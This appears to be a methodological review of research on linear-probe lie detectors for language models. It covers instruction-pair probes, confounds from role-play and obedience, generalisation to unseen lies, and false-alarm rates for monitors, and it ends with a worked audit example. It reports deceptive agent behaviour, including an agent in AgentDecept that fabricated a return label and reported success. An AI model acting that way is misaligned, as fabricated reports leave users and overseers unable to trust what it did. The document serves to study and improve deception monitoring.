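| Reply | Told to deceive | Contradicts its usual answer | Misleads about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true fact, after an instruction to act deceptively | Yes | No | No |
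| "The Earth is flat", in a role the user requested | No | Yes | No |
| A report that leaves out a known failure | No | No | Yes |

Each reply is deceptive under exactly one definition. A probe trained on one set of labels may miss replies labeled deceptive in another set because the definitions differ, and a count of "kinds" of deception can change with the definition.

### Most of the variation comes from the prompt

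Natarajan and colleagues used instruction-pair probes, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher takes a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and presents it as the model's reply, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher then trains a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. The probe's input excludes the last five tokens of the statement, which often reveal whether it is true.

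They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, layers, facts and tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Choice | Variance explained, Gemma | Variance explained, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

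These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers in Gemma, all from the middle of the network onwards, so testing a wider range might have increased the layer's share. Still, the instructions had a large effect in both models, which agrees with Noël's finding that a probe direction for recognising tests depends on the wording of its prompts.

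Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The analysis of variance can't establish this, because instructions also differ in tone, length and the role they assign, and a probe that responded to any of these would depend on the instruction too. The default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which suggests that it partly responds to pretending.

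### Choosing the probe after seeing the results

Natarajan and colleagues next wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. They report AUC, the same measure as AUROC.

| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | In advance | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | On held-out examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
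| Best specialised probe for each dataset | After testing all of them on that dataset | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a dataset whose prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it knows. The default probe scored 0.374 there, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. One prompt asked the model to protect Boeing's reputation. The default probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest.

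The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic for a working monitor. Keeping the highest of 16 noisy scores inflates the result, just as keeping the most consistent SAE settings can. Choosing a probe separately for each dataset also raises the average, even without measurement error. Suppose probe A scores 0.8 on one dataset and 0.6 on another, and probe B does the reverse. Each probe averages 0.7, but picking the better one for each dataset gives 0.8. A monitor can't choose this way because its inputs arrive without a label showing which probe will do best.

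Natarajan and colleagues call 0.797 a ceiling found after the fact. To check whether the choice of probe carries over, they picked the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first there 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. The ranking is therefore not just noise, although both halves share the same format and type of prompt.

They also generated a separate dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the default probe for 12. The probes therefore seem to be somewhat specialised. However, the prompts for these datasets told the model to use that type of deception, so a probe may have responded to an instruction similar to the one it was trained on.

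### Better specialised probes do not count kinds of deception

A specialised probe can beat a general one even if deception always changes the activations in the same way. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and deception adds 1 to both. In chat transcripts, variation from other causes has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. In agent logs, these values are swapped. The best probe for each dataset relies mostly on the coordinate that varies less in that dataset for reasons other than deception.

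| Probe | AUROC on chats | AUROC on agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best for chats | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Best for agent logs | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Equal weight on both coordinates | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These scores look like evidence for two kinds of deception, but the example has only one. The probes differ because the background variation differs.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a good universal probe that deception is one thing inside the network. Suppose there are three unrelated kinds of deception, and each moves the activation by 3 standard deviations along its own perpendicular direction. A single probe that points equally along all three directions would still have an AUROC of 0.89 for each kind.

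Natarajan and colleagues also grouped the probes by how similarly they scored the test replies. The 16 deception probes fell into four clusters, one of which contained only the counterfeiting probe. Some probes, such as those for evasion and white lies, are nearly interchangeable. But the clusters don't show that Gemma has four kinds of deception, because they group probes rather than activations, and their number depends on how similar two probes must be to share a cluster. The average correlation between probes in the cluster with concealment and overt lies was only 0.53, so a stricter cut-off would split it.

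### Lies that the probe has not seen

Goyal and colleagues tested how far a lie detector generalises. They mainly wanted to know how much access, data and computing power an auditor needs, so they varied all three while training detectors on four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They generated the training lies with prompts that told a model to deceive. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model otherwise answered that question correctly.

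| Training transcripts | Information available | Test lies | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | No hidden layers | Same type | 0.90 |
| 100 | One hidden layer | Same type | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One hidden layer | Same type | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | All layers tested | Same type | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | All layers tested | New types | 0.67 |

For familiar lies, access to one hidden layer helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts, and further layers added little. For new types of lies, neither more access nor more transcripts reliably solved the problem. Whenever the detector used hidden layers, more transcripts slightly lowered its average performance on these new types, probably because it became more specialised in the training lies. An auditor who has one layer and plenty of transcripts may therefore gain more by asking for examples of other types of lies than for the remaining layers.

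How much access an auditor needs depends on the task. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors that used only the final yes-or-no output did no better than guessing. Detection improved with the addition of the raw score, the last hidden layer and the first hidden layer, but the middle hidden layer added almost nothing. These were small artificial classifiers, so the numbers may not apply to language models, but the problem is relevant to any auditor who relies on activations that a developer supplies.

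The worst results on new lies came from multiple-choice questions in which the user states a harmful purpose and the model picks a wrong answer. With 3,000 training transcripts, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Earlier work suggests one reason. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that stating a harmful intent reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on two-option questions from 100 to 48.1 percent. A feature linked to refusal reduced the model's attention to the correct answer, and steering against that feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent.

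Guessing would give about the same accuracy as the observed 48.1 percent. A model that always chose the wrong answer on purpose would score near zero, although this model might be doing so on only half the questions. These "lies" may therefore have more in common with refusals than with instructed lying. This is better evidence for a separate mechanism than a difference in probe scores, because the researchers intervened on the mechanism. It is unknown whether Llama and Mistral work the same way.

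### Role-play separates truth from obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes from earlier work on 8,916 replies from three models. Half of the replies came from ordinary assistants and half from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe can succeed on this test just by detecting the character prompt, so the researchers also placed the true and false replies after the same character prompt.

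They added a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, the answer to 7 + 6 must be in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUROC for true answers in Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data for the probe | Replies with their own prompts | Replies with the same prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
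| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes, which come from earlier work, all ranked the true answers below the false ones in the last test, so they had learned something related to obedience. This is the nuisance problem in a safety setting. In ordinary data, an honest answer usually also follows instructions, and a probe can rely on either property.

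The last probe is the researchers' own. Its training data included prompts that ordered the model to answer falsely, so that obedience no longer went with truth. The probe scored above 0.9 for all three models, whether true and false replies had separate character prompts or the same one. This is good evidence that a linear probe can track whether a reply contradicts the model's usual answer, even during role-play. Its perfect score in the obedience test is less impressive, because the researchers had built the training data to remove that confounder. They also found signs of other confounders. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all their confounder tests but scored 0.171 when true and false replies had the same character prompt.

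A probe that detects statements that contradict the usual answer would also flag a fictional character's claim that the earth is flat. If users often ask for fiction, an auditor would have to count those flags as false alarms.

### A useful detector and its false alarms

*AgentDecept* offers more favourable evidence, in a setting closer to how people use AI agents. Zhang and colleagues built 477 everyday computer tasks that put some pressure on the agent to misreport the result, such as a notice from a supposed authority or a corrupted file. In one case, an agent could not forward a return label because the file was unreadable, so it wrote its own "return label", sent that instead and reported success.

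A judge model compared each agent's report with the record and distinguished false claims, concealment and evasive wording. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect the deceptive reports. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on real runs.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs with false claims that the probe caught |
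|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

An alarm that catches more than half of such runs could be useful, especially alongside other checks. The middle row is based on only 37 positive examples, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 41 to 71 percent. A combined alarm for all three types of deception caught only 35.9 percent at the same false-alarm target. Nearly all its positive examples were false claims, so the result is weak evidence about concealment or evasive wording.

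The false-alarm rates apply to single turns, but an agent takes many. If false alarms are independent and each neutral turn has a 2 percent chance of one, the chance of at least one in ten turns is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

If each turn has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, 28 percent of 16-turn runs, the average length in *AgentDecept*, will have at least one. But false alarms in the same run are rarely independent, because one odd feature of a task can cause several. The share of ten-turn runs with a false alarm could therefore be anywhere from 2 percent, if all the alarms fall in the same runs, to 20 percent, if no run has more than one.

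The reported AUROC suggests that the rate was low in this test. An AUROC of 0.979 means that the probe puts about 2.1 percent of pairs of a deceptive and an honest run in the wrong order. At the 2 percent threshold it misses 43.2 percent of deceptive runs, and each of those ranks below every honest run that sets off the alarm. If $f$ is the share of honest runs flagged, then

$$0.432\, f \le 0.021, \qquad f \le 0.049$$

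This assumes that the AUROC compares whole runs using the same score that triggers the alarm. The 5 percent limit is far below the 18 percent expected if turns were independent, so probably either the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs or the turns used to set the threshold were unlike the rest. Reporting the false-alarm rate per run would settle the matter.

The rate matters a great deal when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are deceptive and the alarm catches 57 of them.

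| Honest runs flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 198 | 22% |
| 5% | 495 | 10% |
| 18% | 1,782 | 3% |

These results don't show how the deceptive agents work inside, because the probe didn't use their activations. Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts from Google's Gemini models to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted the probe to GLM's activations as it read them. The three types are also categories the researchers defined for the labels, rather than something they discovered in either model.

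### A worked review of "the model has three kinds of deception"

In an invented audit of a language model, assessors collect 6,000 replies that a judge model has labelled deceptive and average each reply's activations at one middle layer. They fit Gaussian mixtures with one to six components, and the three-component mixture has the best BIC. Another language model reads examples from each component and names the components "fabrication", "concealment" and "flattery". The assessors then train one probe per component to distinguish its replies from honest ones. These probes have an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for a single general probe. The assessors conclude that "the model has three kinds of deception".

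The probe scores add little support because each specialised probe learns to recognise a region that the mixture has already defined. If a single round cloud of activations were cut into three wedges, separate probes could recognise those too, even though the wedges all belong to one cloud.

The claim contains several smaller ones, which need different checks.

| Check | Result that would sink the claim | Wording that a pass permits |
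|---|---|---|
| Relabel the replies using another definition of deception | One component loses most of its replies | "Under both definitions, ..." |
| Refit with other component shapes and more replies | The preferred number changes | "Three components fit best across the shapes and sample sizes tested" |
| Run the same analysis on honest replies to the same prompts | The honest replies form the same three groups | "The groups are specific to deceptive replies" |
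| Refit with new prompts and seeds | A group often fails to return | "The groups recur in new samples" |
| Repeat on copies of the model with random weights | The copies show the same groups | "Training produced the groups" |
| Test each name on examples that separate the behaviour from topic and format | A group follows the topic or format | "This group contains fabricated claims" |
| Patch activations from one group to another | The model's behaviour changes no more than with a random direction | "This change affects how the model deceives" |

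Suppose the assessors run these checks and find that all three components remain under the second definition, but that BIC selects two components with 1,500 replies, three with 6,000 and five with 24,000. The selected number will tend to keep rising with the sample size if the true groups are not exactly Gaussian, so the audit has to drop the number three from its conclusion.

The honest replies also split into three groups. Most "concealment" replies fall in the same group as honest business emails, and most "flattery" replies in the same group as honest product reviews, so these two components seem to follow the type of text. If the assessors subtract the activation of the honest reply to each prompt from that of the deceptive one, only "fabrication" still forms a separate group. It appears in 19 of 20 refits (95 percent interval, 76 to 99 percent) and in none of 20 random networks.

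The name also needs correcting, because on new examples the group includes false reports of the model's own actions, such as a claim to have sent an email, but not invented facts about the world. Patching activations out of the group changes whether the model admits a failure in 12 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for patching along a random direction. That difference is too small to support a claim that the model uses the group without many more runs.

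The audit could then say: "At the layer tested, false reports of the model's own actions form a group distinct from honest replies to the same prompts. The group recurred in 19 of 20 refits and did not appear in networks with random weights. We have not shown that the model uses it, and we do not know how many kinds of deception the model has."

The three probes might still be good alarms, even though two of their names were wrong. To use them as alarms, the assessors would need to fix the thresholds in advance and measure errors on new runs that resemble the intended use, but they would not need to show that the groups are natural or that the model uses them. The report should give the number of false alarms per run and the share caught of each type of deception the alarm is supposed to cover. The combined alarm needs its own test, because if each probe flags a different 2 percent of honest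 runs, the three together flag 6 percent.

Suppose that test covers 2,000 honest and 200 deceptive runs, and the combined alarm flags 100 of the honest runs and 130 of the deceptive ones. The assessors can then report a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 65 percent for runs like these. They should measure both rates again after any update to the model, because new training can change the activations even if the model's replies look much the same.
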